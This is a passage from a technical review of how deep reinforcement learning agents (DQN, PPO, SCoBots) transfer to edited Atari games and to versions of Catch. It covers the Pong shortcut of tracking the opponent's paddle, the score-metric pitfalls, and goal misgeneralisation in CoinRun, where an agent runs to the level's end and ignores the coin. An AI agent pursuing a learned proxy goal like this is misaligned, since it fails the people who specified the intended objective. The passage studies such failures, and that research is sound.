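For the 15 games, Blüml and colleagues picked edits that made most agents do worse and that they expected to leave people's performance steady or improve it. The results are therefore good evidence that such edits exist, but they can't show how often making a game easier hurts a trained agent.

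### Does a lower score reveal a shortcut?

In Kangaroo, the player can earn points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit or climbing to rescue a baby kangaroo. Removing the monkeys and the falling coconuts makes the climb safe. But an agent may have learned to score only by punching monkeys, and it would then score zero even if it perceived everything on the screen correctly.

People's scores are partial evidence against this objection. They scored 2,431 without any monkeys, so many points were still available. People also scored 12,192 in Seaquest with no enemies to shoot, although Delfosse and colleagues describe the game as rewarding players only for shooting enemies. The game must award points for something else too, presumably for bringing rescued divers to the surface.

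So the agents had missed a way of scoring that people found, but whether they had learned the wrong goal depends on what the goal was. DQN was trained only to increase its score, and its 9,669 points in the original Kangaroo are about 21 times the human average. Punching monkeys instead of rescuing the baby may defeat the purpose of the game as people see it, but it is an effective way to earn points.

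As a further check, Delfosse and colleagues ran a comparison with agents trained on the edited game. They used PPO and trained each agent for 10 million frames. The last column gives the normalised score used earlier, where 0 is the score of random play and 1 is the score of the agent trained on the target.

| Game and edit | Trained on original | Trained on edited game | Random play | Normalised score |
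|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 | 0.14 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 456 | 2,228 | 135 | 0.15 |
| Frostbite, still ice floes | 265 | 991 | 59 | 0.22 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 496 | 1,181 | 109 | 0.36 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 24.6 | 32.7 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |

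The first five rows show real losses from the change of game, because agents trained on the edited versions scored well above the transferred agents. All five transferred agents still beat random play. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the agents trained on the edited game also scored zero, so the transferred agents' zeros are not evidence that their earlier training hurt them. People reached 50,000 points in Donkey Kong without barrels. The agents probably had the same exploration problem there as in Freeway, since without barrels they can earn nothing until they reach the end of the level.

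The scores from random play in the 2025 study fit this explanation. They fell from 71 to 8 in Frostbite, from 70 to 0 in Seaquest and from 1,534 to 520 in River Raid with restricted firing. These versions are easier for someone who understands the aim of the game, but harder for a player who scores by accident.

One River Raid edit changes only the rewards. Shooting a fuel depot, which used to earn points, now loses 80. DQN's score fell from 14,030 to 5,530, but a frozen agent could not have detected the new rule from the screen. The agent in the corridor with swapped exits had the same problem.

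Colour changes leave the rules alone, but they are a less clean test than they seem because DQN receives the game in greyscale and people see it in colour. A person can see a red boxer as easily as a white one, but in greyscale red becomes a middling grey that may be hard to tell from the ring. Some of the collapse could therefore come from low contrast between the ring and the opponent or player. This explanation doesn't require the network to have learned a shortcut, although a network that can't cope with lower contrast is still brittle.

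When the cars in Freeway were stopped, DQN made no crossings, while people and IMPALA both made about 35. DQN may have learned to wait until a car has passed, as suspected in the built-in variants, and would then wait forever in front of one that never moves, but the study doesn't record which actions the agent chose.

Removing only the suspected cue from a game gives stronger evidence that an agent relies on a shortcut. One Pong variant does this by making the opponent stand still after it returns the ball.

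### Agents that receive objects instead of pixels

If agents fail because they depend on how the screen looks, giving them the positions and types of the objects might help. Blüml and colleagues tested several such agents, all trained with PPO. Some received simplified images with the background removed or plain shapes in place of the objects, and others received lists of numbers.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) gives scores for a version of Boxing recoloured with a red player and a blue opponent. The agent that received ordinary images dropped from 96 to −2, and one that received the objects' pixels without the background dropped from 97 to 77. The agents that received plain shapes or numbers kept nearly their full scores, between 96 and 100. This stability is largely by design, because their inputs contain no colours.

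Dividing the screen into objects makes an agent somewhat less dependent on appearance, but it can also make the agent depend on how the objects are labeled. When all the enemies in Amidar became pigs, the score of an agent that received a separate image for each kind of object fell from 526 to 108, while the ordinary image agent's score only went from 565 to 555. When the player's own character changed instead, the ordinary agent fell to 150 and the other agent scored 527.

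Most of these agents also failed when the way a game works changed. In Kangaroo without dangers, they all scored 0, like the PPO agent that saw pixels. The SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees over named objects and their relations, were the most robust, losing less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games. Their rules might be less tied to the details of the training game, but they may also benefit from the human knowledge used to define the objects and relations.

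### Rebuilding the games to change their rules

Editing memory can only change what the game stores there. The ladders in Kangaroo, for example, are fixed parts of the program, so HackAtari can't move them. *JAXtari* avoids this limit by rebuilding the games from scratch, so researchers can change the rules, objects or rewards in the code. They can move or add ladders, turn a bonus into a penalty, or replace coconuts with larger fireballs.

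A rebuilt game differs slightly from the original. To keep the differences small, the developers had language models extract the rules from the old manuals and check the new code against them. People then played the two versions side by side to compare them. PPO agents learn at similar rates in both, but according to the paper, small differences in timing and randomness prevent an agent trained on the original from playing the rebuilt game directly.

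The developers repeated the zero-shot test on 15 of the rebuilt games. They trained PPO agents on each unmodified game for 10 million steps, with three random seeds, and then tested the frozen agents on its variants, with 10 games per seed. Performance fell for most combinations of game and edit, including some simplifications and some new images that didn't change the rules, and it rarely improved. Because PPO is not value-based, these results support the general finding that agents are brittle but are not direct evidence about DQN.

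They also don't isolate the effect of making a game easier. The available edits include smaller paddles, faster enemies and penalties for actions that used to earn points, and a trained agent should lose points on many of these. *JAXtari* cautions that some edits change the difficulty or the best strategy, and recommends reporting the different kinds of edit separately.

The paper also treats the average absolute change as a sign of consistent collapse. This average would be above zero even if gains and losses were equally common, so the signed changes are better evidence.

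The main advantage of the rebuilt games may be their speed. On one graphics processor, PPO can train on pixels for 100 million steps in less than an hour. At that rate, researchers could train an agent from scratch on every edited game and find out which zeros come from poor transfer and which from games where an untrained agent has nothing to learn from.

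## Pong: an agent that follows its opponent instead of the ball

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down the right side of the screen and tries to hit the ball past the computer's paddle on the left. The first side to reach 21 points wins, and the score is the player's points minus the opponent's. The opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height roughly matches the ball's. An agent that keeps its own paddle level with the opponent's will therefore often hit the ball without using the ball's position.

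### How the shortcut came to light

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found this shortcut in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* while inspecting a SCoBot, an agent that uses a decision tree over named objects. The researchers train a small neural network with PPO, then convert it into the tree, which a person can read. On one Pong screen, the tree chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

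To find out why this worked, the researchers let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every 10 frames. The correlation between the two heights was 0.996, where 1 would mean they always moved in step. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue.

The opponent was then made invisible but kept playing. An agent that watched the ball could still have returned it. The SCoBots and the ordinary PPO agents, which learn from images, dropped to the level of random play. DQN agents did similarly worse, and one that easily beat the visible opponent could not return the ball once the opponent was hidden.

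An agent can play Pong well without the shortcut. A SCoBot trained without the opponent in its list of objects scored 17.5 on normal Pong, versus 17.2 with the full list, and it could also play when the opponent was hidden. Rewarding the agent for keeping its paddle close to the ball also removed its dependence on the opponent. This reward sped up early learning too, because a random player otherwise needs about 2,230 steps to receive its first reward in Pong.

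*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) suggested this problem, based on scores alone, before Delfosse and colleagues described it as previously unknown. Its agents, small networks with one hidden layer, often won with the full 21 points against an opponent that always tracked the ball. Against a person, or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time, they did no better than random actions. The paper suggests that the agents had used the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of where the ball was.

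### What the pixel maps showed

Importance maps highlight the parts of the screen that most affect a network's output. For the PPO and DQN agents, the maps highlighted the ball and both paddles. This shows that the opponent's position affects the output, but not how the network uses it. An agent that watches the ball and aims past the opponent, as a good player would, can produce the same map as one that uses the opponent's position to locate the ball.

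The maps are also evidence against the simplest account of the shortcut, in which the agent ignores the ball. A DQN might infer the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and still use the ball to judge when it will arrive.

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), an earlier study of such maps, concluded that a Pong agent that won over 95% of the time had overfitted to its opponent. As the ball approached, the map highlighted little besides the agent's own paddle, and the study inferred that the agent was exploiting the predictable movements of the ball and the opponent. Because the map did not highlight the opponent's paddle, it could not have revealed that paddle as a cue.

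### An opponent that stands still

Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test because a screen with only one paddle is itself unfamiliar to the agent. Blüml and colleagues used a variant that keeps both paddles visible. While the ball is moving towards the agent, the software holds the opponent still by repeatedly resetting its vertical position to the previous value. The opponent moves normally again once the agent hits the ball.

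The table gives the scores and the performance change defined earlier, where −100% means a fall to chance.

| Player | Normal opponent | Opponent stands still | Performance change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |
| Random play | −20.6 | −20.6 | |

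DQN went from winning by about 21 to 2 to losing by about 21 to 6. This is still better than random play, which wins less than one point per game. DQN's 95% interval for the score difference is −17 to −12, compared with −21 to −20 for random play. i-DQN, the worst of the agents, also stayed slightly above random play, so none of these results is negative transfer by the zero-shot definition used here.

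A Pong agent can't score much below chance. The lowest possible score is −21, only 0.4 points below random play, so an agent that never returned the ball would score almost the same as a random one.

People also lost badly, and the interval for their score against the still opponent, −17 to −6, includes DQN's score. But people did no worse when the opponent stopped moving, while DQN's score fell by 34 points.

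IMPALA's small drop could be noise, because its two intervals overlap. It trained against the same opponent as the other agents, so training against that opponent doesn't always produce the shortcut. Two of the PPO agents with simplified images also support this. Both could still see the opponent's paddle, but they scored 12 against the still opponent, compared with −15 for ordinary PPO. The ball may have been easier to pick out in their images, but the scores don't establish that.

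DQN still wins about six points per game, which fits the shortcut quite well. When the opponent freezes, its paddle stays at the height from which the ball set off. An agent that stays level with it will miss steep shots but return flat ones. Hiding the opponent removes this information, which might be why it reduced agents to the level of random play.

This test also leaves room for another explanation. In normal games the ball and the opponent's paddle are almost always at similar heights, so a still opponent produces combinations that were rare in training, and the network's value estimates could be wrong simply because these positions are unfamiliar. Measuring how often the agent's paddle stops level with the opponent's would help separate the two explanations.

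### The kill shot and training by self-play

The built-in opponent affects how agents score as well as how they return the ball. He, Rammohan and colleagues (2022) observed in *Does DQN really learn?* that after a few million steps a DQN perfects a "kill shot", aimed at the upper or lower part of the court, that the built-in opponent can't return. Because this shot always works, the agent has little incentive to learn anything else about the game.

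They therefore trained DQNs against earlier copies of themselves. Pong's court is symmetrical, so one network can play on either side if the software mirrors the image. They compared two training schemes:

- In Pool, the agent plays against a copy drawn at random from its five most recent saved versions. The scheme saves a new version every 250,000 steps.
- In Chainer, the agent plays only against its immediate predecessor. Once it wins by an average of more than 15 points over 10 games, it becomes the next opponent. The first opponent in the chain is a standard DQN, trained for 45 million steps against the built-in opponent.

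The self-play agents beat the standard DQN easily. The first, fourth and seventh Chainer agents won by averages of 16.7, 19.5 and 20 points. Pool agents won by 18.2 points after 0.5 million steps, 15.1 after 4 million, 20.2 after 10 million and 20.4 after 25 million.

The first Chainer result is weak evidence because that agent had trained against this same DQN. The Pool agents had played only copies of themselves, so their results are more informative. Half a million steps of self-play were enough to beat the standard DQN, which had 90 times as much training. For the standard DQN, this was a zero-shot test against a new opponent, and it lost by 18.2 points, about as badly as i-DQN lost to the stationary opponent.

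He and colleagues also measured how hard each agent was to beat by freezing it and training a new opponent against it. The new opponent was beating the standard DQN 21 to 0 within about 1 million steps. Later Pool and Chainer agents were harder to beat than earlier ones over 6 million steps. The paper doesn't report how the self-play agents did against the built-in opponent, so it's unclear whether they lost any skill there.

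Self-play probably weakens the paddle shortcut, because early copies of an agent move erratically and their paddle positions are a poor guide to where the ball is. He and colleagues did not test this directly, but they checked what the networks had learned about the ball using a linear probe, a simple regression that tries to predict a fact about the game from a network's internal activity. The probe used the 512 values in the last hidden layer to predict the height at which the ball would reach the agent's side, up to 30 steps ahead.

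| Network | Mean squared error | Share of variation explained ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DQN | 277 | 0.41 |
| Pool | 212 | 0.55 |
| Chainer | 202 | 0.57 |

Guessing the average height every time is a fairer baseline for these errors than the paper's random guessing, which has an error of about 1,600 and makes all three networks look very well informed. The error of this constant guess equals the variance. Since $R^2$ is 1 minus the error divided by the variance, the figures imply a variance of about 470. In pixels, the typical error is about 22 for the constant guess, 17 for the standard DQN and 14 for Chainer, on a court 82 pixels high. Self-play therefore improved the prediction moderately.

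The probe can't show where the information about the ball's position came from. If the opponent was tracking the ball in the test frames, the regression could have recovered part of that position from the network's response to the opponent's paddle.

### Noise, grid lines and inverted colours

Changing only the picture doesn't change how the opponent behaves, so its paddle remains as good a cue as before. Hsu, Shen and Chen (2018), in *Transferring Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Objective and Augmentation*, made four versions of Pong this way, by adding random noise, drawing grid lines over the screen, inverting the colours, or shrinking the picture to 75% of its size. All their agents were DQNs.

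A DQN trained on normal Pong for 10 million frames scored −15.9 with mild noise and −20.9 with inverted colours, averaged over 10 games. Random play scores about −20.7 in both variants because it ignores the screen. The agent therefore beat chance with noise but was indistinguishable from it with inverted colours, where it won about one point across the ten games.

Hsu and colleagues also continued training the network on each version and compared it with a DQN trained from scratch on that version, which they call the "random baseline" because its initial weights are random. Their transfer score, capped at 2, is the fine-tuned agent's performance relative to the scratch agent's, so a value below 1 means negative transfer.

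The fine-tuned agent reached the cap with noise, but with inverted colours it scored below 1 and failed to learn the game, although DQNs starting from random weights could learn it. This is negative transfer in the stricter sense, because the fine-tuned agent did worse than those DQNs after equal practice on the target. The score is a ratio, which is an awkward measure in Pong because game scores can be negative, but the learning curves, averaged over three runs, show the same failure.

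The difficulty of the new version does not seem to explain the difference. In the same study, agents trained on a home-made Breakout with a wide paddle learned faster than agents trained from scratch when the paddle shrank, even to a sixth of its original width. Inverting the colours doesn't make Pong harder for a person, but it changes the brightness of nearly every pixel the network receives.

To repair the damage, Hsu and colleagues split the DQN into an encoder $F$, which turns the screen into features, and a second part that turns features into action values. They keep the old second part and train a new encoder for the target game, so that its features resemble the old ones. A classifier $D$ estimates the probability that a set of features came from the source game. With $s_S$ and $s_T$ for source and target screens, the classifier and the new encoder minimise, respectively,

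$$L_D = -\log D(F_S(s_S)) - \log\bigl(1 - D(F_T(s_T))\bigr), \qquad L_G = -\log D(F_T(s_T))$$

As the classifier learns to tell the two games apart, the encoder learns to make them look alike. This reduced the negative transfer on inverted Pong and saved at least a million frames of training on the grid, inverted and shrunken versions.

The best results came from also inverting 30% of the frames during the original training. But as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge, this agent had already practised on inverted screens, so its strong start on inverted Pong isn't transfer to an unfamiliar game.

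### Losing a skill or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can do badly in a changed game because it no longer acts sensibly, or because it competently does something other than what earned reward in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls the second failure goal misgeneralisation. Its main example is CoinRun, a platform game where the agent must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers placed it randomly, the agent still dodged the obstacles and ran to the end, usually ignoring the coin.

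The agents were trained with PPO, so this isn't a result about Q-networks. PPO trains a policy and a separate network, the critic, which estimates future reward, and here the two had learned different things. The critic gave high values to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made that wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, moving away from the location with the critic's highest value estimate. A DQN chooses its actions from its value estimates, so its behaviour can't conflict with them in this way.

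Scores alone would have hidden much of the problem. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59% of levels, only slightly more than a baseline agent's 55.5%. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, and the standard agent's small advantage may come only from avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training reduced the failure. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved their results by placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level.

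Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test. They compare how well two explanations predict the agent's movements $\tau$: that it is pursuing some goal, or that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agent}}(\tau) > p_{\text{device}}(\tau)$$

where each side averages over many possible goals or rules. In a small gridworld, a policy that walked reliably to the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. One that had memorised a single route and moved at random elsewhere had a probability of 7%.

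Inverted Pong looks like a loss of skill, since the agent won almost no points and nothing suggests that it was doing anything else well. The agent's failure against a stationary opponent is harder to classify. Delfosse and colleagues treat the shortcut as a misaligned goal, which is reasonable for the SCoBot because its decision tree explicitly compares the paddles' vertical positions. For DQN, the evidence better supports a narrower description, a failure of skill in which the agent is still trying to return the ball but locates it with a cue that no longer works.

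Testing against a motionless opponent can't show whether the agent is following its opponent's paddle or is simply stuck, because the agent would end up motionless in either case. An opponent that moved away from the ball's height would distinguish the two, because an agent following the paddle would promptly move the wrong way every time.

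## Catch and cross-game Atari tests: when pre-training slows later learning

Inverted Pong was a single case in which a trained network learned a new version of a game worse than a fresh network did. Sabatelli and Geurts (2021), in *On The Transferability of Deep-Q Networks*, looked for the same effect on a larger scale. They moved trained networks between ten Atari games and then between four versions of the small game Catch. In most cases the earlier training slowed later learning, and they concluded that deep Q-networks are "barely" transferable.

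Fine-tuning looked much more effective on Atari variants, where Rusu and colleagues' fine-tuned agents beat agents trained from scratch on 67 of 69 variants. A difference in procedure may explain part of the gap. Before fine-tuning, Sabatelli and Geurts replaced the last layer of each trained network with random weights, so the network kept its features but lost its action values.

### The area ratio

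A learning curve plots an agent's score against its training time, and the area under the curve is the score added up over the whole run. The study's measure, the area ratio, compares a pre-trained agent with one trained from scratch on the same game:

$$r = \frac{A_{\text{pre}} - A_{\text{scratch}}}{A_{\text{scratch}}}$$

If the agent trained from scratch has an area of 100 and the pre-trained agent has 60, the ratio is (60 − 100) / 100 = −0.4. Both agents have practiced the target game equally at every point on the curve, so a negative ratio normally means negative transfer on average over the run. The ratio combines learning speed with final score, so a pre-trained agent that starts well can have a positive ratio even if it finishes with a lower score than the agent trained from scratch.

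When a game is easy to learn, the possible gain from pre-training is smaller than the possible loss. If the agent trained from scratch averages 95% of the best possible score over the run, even a perfect pre-trained agent only reaches 1/0.95 − 1, or about 0.05. A pre-trained agent that never scores gets −1, however fast the other agent learned.

The ratio can have the wrong sign when scores can fall below zero. If the area is −10 from scratch and −5 after pre-training, the pre-trained agent did better, but the ratio is (−5 + 10) / (−10) = −0.5 because dividing by a negative area reverses the sign.

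### Two matrices of ten Atari games

The study used Double DQN and a related algorithm, DQV. Sabatelli (2022) explains in *Contributions to Deep Transfer Learning* that DQV trains one network to estimate the value of each state and another to estimate the value of each action. Both learn from the same target, the reward plus the discounted value that the first network gives the next state. The study describes resetting the last layer of the action-value network but doesn't say what happened to the state-value network.

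Sabatelli and Geurts chose games that their agents could learn. Some are alike, such as Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist, both set in mazes, and others have little in common. They tested each algorithm on 90 pairs of source and target games. The study's matrices have sources as rows and targets as columns, the reverse of the layout used earlier. The table below summarises each column, showing how well nine sources transferred to one target.

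| Target game | DQV: positive ratios | DQV: range | Double DQN: positive ratios | Double DQN: range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Heist | 0 of 9 | −1 to −0.123 | 0 of 9 | −0.466 to −0.046 |
| Boxing | 1 of 9 | −0.893 to 0.024 | 6 of 9 | −1.179 to 0.245 |
| Crazy Climber | 1 of 9 | −1 to 0.037 | 0 of 9 | −1 to −0.064 |
| Enduro | 0 of 9 | −0.852 to −0.033 | 3 of 9 | −0.085 to 0.014 |
| Fishing Derby | 9 of 9 | 0.190 to 0.726 | 5 of 9 | −0.267 to 0.039 |
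| Frostbite | 6 of 9 | −0.024 to 0.729 | not used | |
| Gopher | not used | | 8 of 9 | −0.019 to 0.072 |
| Ice Hockey | not used | | 6 of 9 | −0.092 to 0.019 |
| James Bond | 7 of 9 | −0.410 to 0.973 | 3 of 9 | −0.235 to 0.071 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 4 of 9 | −0.184 to 0.218 | 1 of 9 | −0.039 to 0.001 |
| Pong | 0 of 9 | −3.083 to −0.466 | 3 of 9 | −3.013 to 0.936 |
| Zaxxon | 0 of 9 | −1 to −0.076 | not used | |

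DQV has 28 positive ratios and 62 negative ones, while Double DQN has 35 positive, 54 negative and one zero. Many of these signs could be noise, because the study reports no spread for any of the ratios, and 41 of Double DQN's lie within 0.05 of zero, compared with 11 of DQV's. Sabatelli and Geurts describe Double DQN's usual result as absent transfer.

Transfer was no better between similar games. A DQV agent pre-trained on Ms. Pac-Man had a ratio of −0.985 on Bank Heist, and one pre-trained on Bank Heist had a ratio of −0.089 on Ms. Pac-Man.

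A few agents may have done worse than chance throughout their training. In Crazy Climber, three pre-trained agents have a ratio of −1, meaning they scored almost nothing. According to Sabatelli, random play scores about 10,780 in this game, roughly a tenth of what a trained DQV agent scores. A technical fault in the runs could also explain such low scores.

### Negative scores in Pong and Fishing Derby

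If scores can't be negative, the ratio can't fall below −1. Twelve of the 180 ratios are below −1, all in Pong or Boxing, where scores can be negative. The study therefore seems to have used raw scores, without shifting them above zero first.

The lowest ratio, −3.083, belongs to a DQV agent that learned Fishing Derby and then Pong. Rearranging the definition gives

$$A_{\text{pre}} = (1 + r)\,A_{\text{scratch}} = -2.083\,A_{\text{scratch}}$$

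If the agent trained from scratch averaged 5 points per game over its training, the pre-trained agent averaged −10.4, so pre-training did severe harm. If the agent trained from scratch averaged −5, the pre-trained agent averaged +10.4, so pre-training helped greatly. All nine DQV ratios for Pong are negative. On raw scores, then, the nine sources either all harmed learning or all helped it, depending on whether the from-scratch agent's average was positive or negative, which the paper doesn't report.

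Pre-training more likely harmed learning. A trained DQV agent wins Pong by 21 points and learns the game quickly, so a long enough run from scratch would have a positive area under its learning curve. The size of these ratios still means little, because early losses and later wins partly cancel and can make the denominator small.

Fishing Derby is more troubling. Random play scores −91.7 and a trained DQV agent scores only 1.12, so the area under the agent's learning curve is almost certainly negative. A positive ratio then means that the pre-trained agent did worse. For example, an average score of −50 from scratch and −86 after pre-training gives a ratio of 0.72. Sabatelli and Geurts single out Fishing Derby as the one game where pre-training always helped DQV, but it may be a game where pre-training always hurt, unless they adjusted the scores in a way that neither text mentions.

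The same doubt affects their example of asymmetry. The DQV ratio is 0.552 from Boxing to Fishing Derby and −0.893 from Fishing Derby to Boxing. They interpret this as transfer helping in the first direction and hurting in the second, but it could be hurting in both. Bank Heist and James Bond make a safer example because their scores don't go below zero. Pre-training on Bank Heist helped a lot on James Bond (0.973), while pre-training on James Bond hurt slightly on Bank Heist (−0.123).

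Negative ratios still outnumber positive ones if we leave out Boxing, Fishing Derby, Ice Hockey and Pong as targets. DQV then has 18 positive ratios and 45 negative ones, and Double DQN has 15 positive, 38 negative and one zero. Double DQN's highest ratio is then 0.072, so pre-training never helped it much in its six remaining target games.

### Four versions of Catch

Atari runs take too long for detailed experiments, so Sabatelli and Geurts turned to Catch. A ball falls down a 21-by-21 grid, sometimes drifting sideways and bouncing off the walls, and the agent moves a paddle along the bottom to catch it. A catch earns 1 and a miss earns 0. There were four versions:

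- In the basic version, the paddle is five cells wide.
- In the small-paddle version, it is two cells wide.
- In the noisy version, the cells around the ball and the paddle take random brightness values.
- In the mirrored version, the picture is upside down, so the ball rises towards the paddle.

A plain DQN with two convolutional layers learned each version from scratch in three to five hours. Over five random seeds, it ended up catching nearly every ball in three versions and about 90% in the version with the small paddle. The basic and mirrored versions were the easiest to learn, and the noisy one was the hardest.

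Sabatelli and Geurts expected transfer to help between all the versions, because the aim, the actions and the rewards are the same. Failing that, they expected the two hardest versions to be good sources, as harder tasks often are for image classifiers. The matrix of area ratios contradicts both predictions:

| Trained first on | Then basic | Then small paddle | Then noisy | Then mirrored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
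| Basic | | −0.026 | −0.486 | −0.479 |
| Small paddle | −0.160 | | −0.121 | −0.248 |
| Noisy | −0.406 | −0.313 | | −0.465 |
| Mirrored | −0.016 | −0.240 | −0.179 | |

All 12 ratios are negative. The problem with signs doesn't arise here because an agent can't catch fewer than zero balls. Two of the ratios are too close to zero to count as harm without a measure of spread, and the other ten average −0.31. Pre-training on the noisy version did the most harm on average. An agent that moved from the basic version to the mirrored one barely improved, although the reverse move did almost no harm.

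Moving from the small paddle to the basic version should have been the easiest change, because an agent that can get a small paddle under the ball can do the same with a larger one. The pre-trained agent was ahead for about the first 25 training epochs. Then it got worse, and by the end it barely matched the agent trained from scratch. If it had kept its old last layer, it might have needed no further training.

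### Transfer from a game to itself

Sabatelli and Geurts next used the same game as both source and target. They trained a DQN on one version of Catch, reset its last layer and trained it on the same version again. In this second round, they either froze the earlier layers and trained only the new last layer, or fine-tuned the whole network.

| Version | Only the last layer trained | Whole network fine-tuned |
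|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.050 | 0.017 |
| Small paddle | 0.141 | −0.218 |
| Noisy | 0.674 | 0.393 |
| Mirrored | 0.059 | −0.236 |

Training only the last layer helped in all four versions, and these agents reached near-perfect play almost at once. The ratio is small in the basic version because an agent trained from scratch learns so quickly that there was hardly any room for improvement.

Fine-tuning the whole network gave a negative ratio in two of the four versions. The learning curves look worse than the ratios, because all the fine-tuned agents started better than those trained from scratch but finished worse. In the noisy version, the fine-tuned agent was catching only about 80% of the balls by the end. Its ratio is still positive, at 0.393, because the agent trained from scratch took so long to learn.

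The frozen networks played almost perfectly, so the old features were good enough. The fine-tuned networks started with the same features, and further training on the same game must have damaged those features, at least for a time.

### Why a new last layer could damage the old ones

Sabatelli and Geurts suggest that a DQN has to keep its features and its action values in step as it learns. A random last layer is out of step with features that are already adapted to the source game. They don't describe a mechanism, but the way networks learn suggests one. The last layer computes

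$$Q(s,a) = w_a \cdot f(s)$$

where $f(s)$ is the list of features and $w_a$ holds the weights for action $a$. If $\delta$ is the gap between the target and the current estimate, a training step pushes the weights in the direction $\delta f(s)$ and the features in the direction $\delta w_a$. When $w_a$ is random, the push on the features is largely random too.

Suppose a single feature has the value 2 and its correct weight is 0.5, so the action's value is 1. Resetting the weight to −0.5 makes the estimate −1, which is 2 too low. With a step size of 0.1, the update moves the weight from −0.5 to −0.1, closer to its correct value. But it also moves the feature from 2 to 1.9, although nothing was wrong with the feature. Freezing the earlier layers keeps the feature at 2.

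Image classifiers face the same disturbance, but Sabatelli found in the thesis that fine-tuning the whole network worked better for them than freezing it. A classifier has the correct labels from its first update, whereas a DQN calculates its targets partly from its own estimates, so a random last layer makes the targets unreliable too. This could be why fine-tuning works for classifiers and fails for DQN.

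To test their explanation, Sabatelli and Geurts built hybrid networks from the last layer of the agents with frozen features and the earlier layers of the fine-tuned agents, then trained all the layers on the same game again. Performance rose, fell and then rose steadily. They attribute the first rise to the trained last layer, the fall to the poor features and the recovery to the two parts readjusting to each other.

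This fits their account, but the hybrid networks were mismatched by design, because each last layer had been trained on different features from the ones it now received. The test shows that mismatched parts can disrupt learning, but not that a mismatch caused the earlier failures.

A more direct test would keep training the original network on the same game without resetting its last layer. If it kept catching every ball, the reset would be the cause. If it got worse anyway, something else would be the cause, perhaps a return to random exploration or an empty replay memory. *Continual World* gave both as probable reasons why repeating a robot-arm task helped less than expected.

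*Fine-Tuning Reinforcement Learning Models Is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* proposes another cause. Early in fine-tuning, an agent may visit only some of the states it used to handle well. Training on those states can make it lose its skill in the others before it reaches them. This probably matters more in long games than in Catch, where every ball falls the full height of the grid and an agent sees most kinds of situation early on.

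### A version of Catch where pre-training helped

In a fifth version, the agent earned a reward only after catching five balls in a row. The DQN trained from scratch never improved. The paddle covers 5/21 of the grid's width, and a random player that caught that share of balls would catch five in a row about once in 1,300 attempts. An agent first trained on the basic version did learn the game, so transfer was positive here.

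Sabatelli and Geurts conclude that positive transfer comes from properties of the target game, not from the features a network has learned. The first half of this conclusion is well supported. Freeway showed the same pattern, with pre-training helping most on mode 1, where most agents trained from scratch never found a reward.

The second half is harder to accept. The study doesn't say whether the agent's last layer was kept or replaced with a random one. If it was random, as in the other transfers, the old features were the only difference between the pre-trained agent and the fresh one, so they must have helped somehow. If it was kept, the agent could already catch nearly every ball.

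### How much of the harm comes from the reset?

The studies of Atari variants kept the whole network and often found that fine-tuning helped. Farebrother and colleagues also tried resetting the later layers, which usually lowered their agents' scores. Given this and the self-transfer results, the reset probably caused part of the negative transfer in the 2021 study.

Discarding the last layer can't have caused all of the negative transfer. The network that failed to relearn inverted Pong had kept its last layer, and in one Hero variant, fine-tuning the whole network gave lower scores than training from scratch. Source and target also have more in common in studies of variants of one game than in studies of different games. Action values learned in Freeway are still informative in heavier traffic, but those learned in Boxing have no obvious use in Zaxxon, so keeping the last layer might not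 have helped between different games.

Catch is also easy to learn from scratch, so a pre-trained agent could gain little there. The variant studies would probably have found smaller benefits if they had used only games where an untrained network finds rewards quickly.

### Freezing and fine-tuning between three Atari games

A year before Sabatelli and Geurts, Tyo and Lipton reset different numbers of layers in Rainbow agents trained on Berzerk, Krull and River Raid, which have the same number of actions (*How Transferable are the Representations Learned by Deep Q Agents?*). They trained a five-layer parent network on each game, then copied its first two or four layers into a new network and gave the rest random weights. They froze the copied layers in some runs and let them keep learning in others. With three runs per condition, the study took 111 runs and more than 35 days of computing.

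The results depended mostly on the target game:

- In Berzerk, transfer made almost no difference. Even an agent with four frozen layers from Berzerk itself learned no faster than one trained from scratch.
- In Krull, fine-tuned agents learned faster and scored higher, whichever game their layers came from.
- In River Raid, every agent with frozen layers did worse than one trained from scratch. With four frozen layers, none of them learned to play usefully, including those with layers from River Raid.

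The River Raid failure conflicts with the self-transfer results on Catch, where frozen features always helped. In River Raid, a good last layer for the four frozen layers existed, because the parent network had one. So the features were adequate, but the agent could not find the right weights for the last layer. This is possibly because the parent's features had adapted to the positions a skilled player reaches, while an agent with a random last layer plays badly and sees other positions. This would matter less in Catch because the game is so simple.

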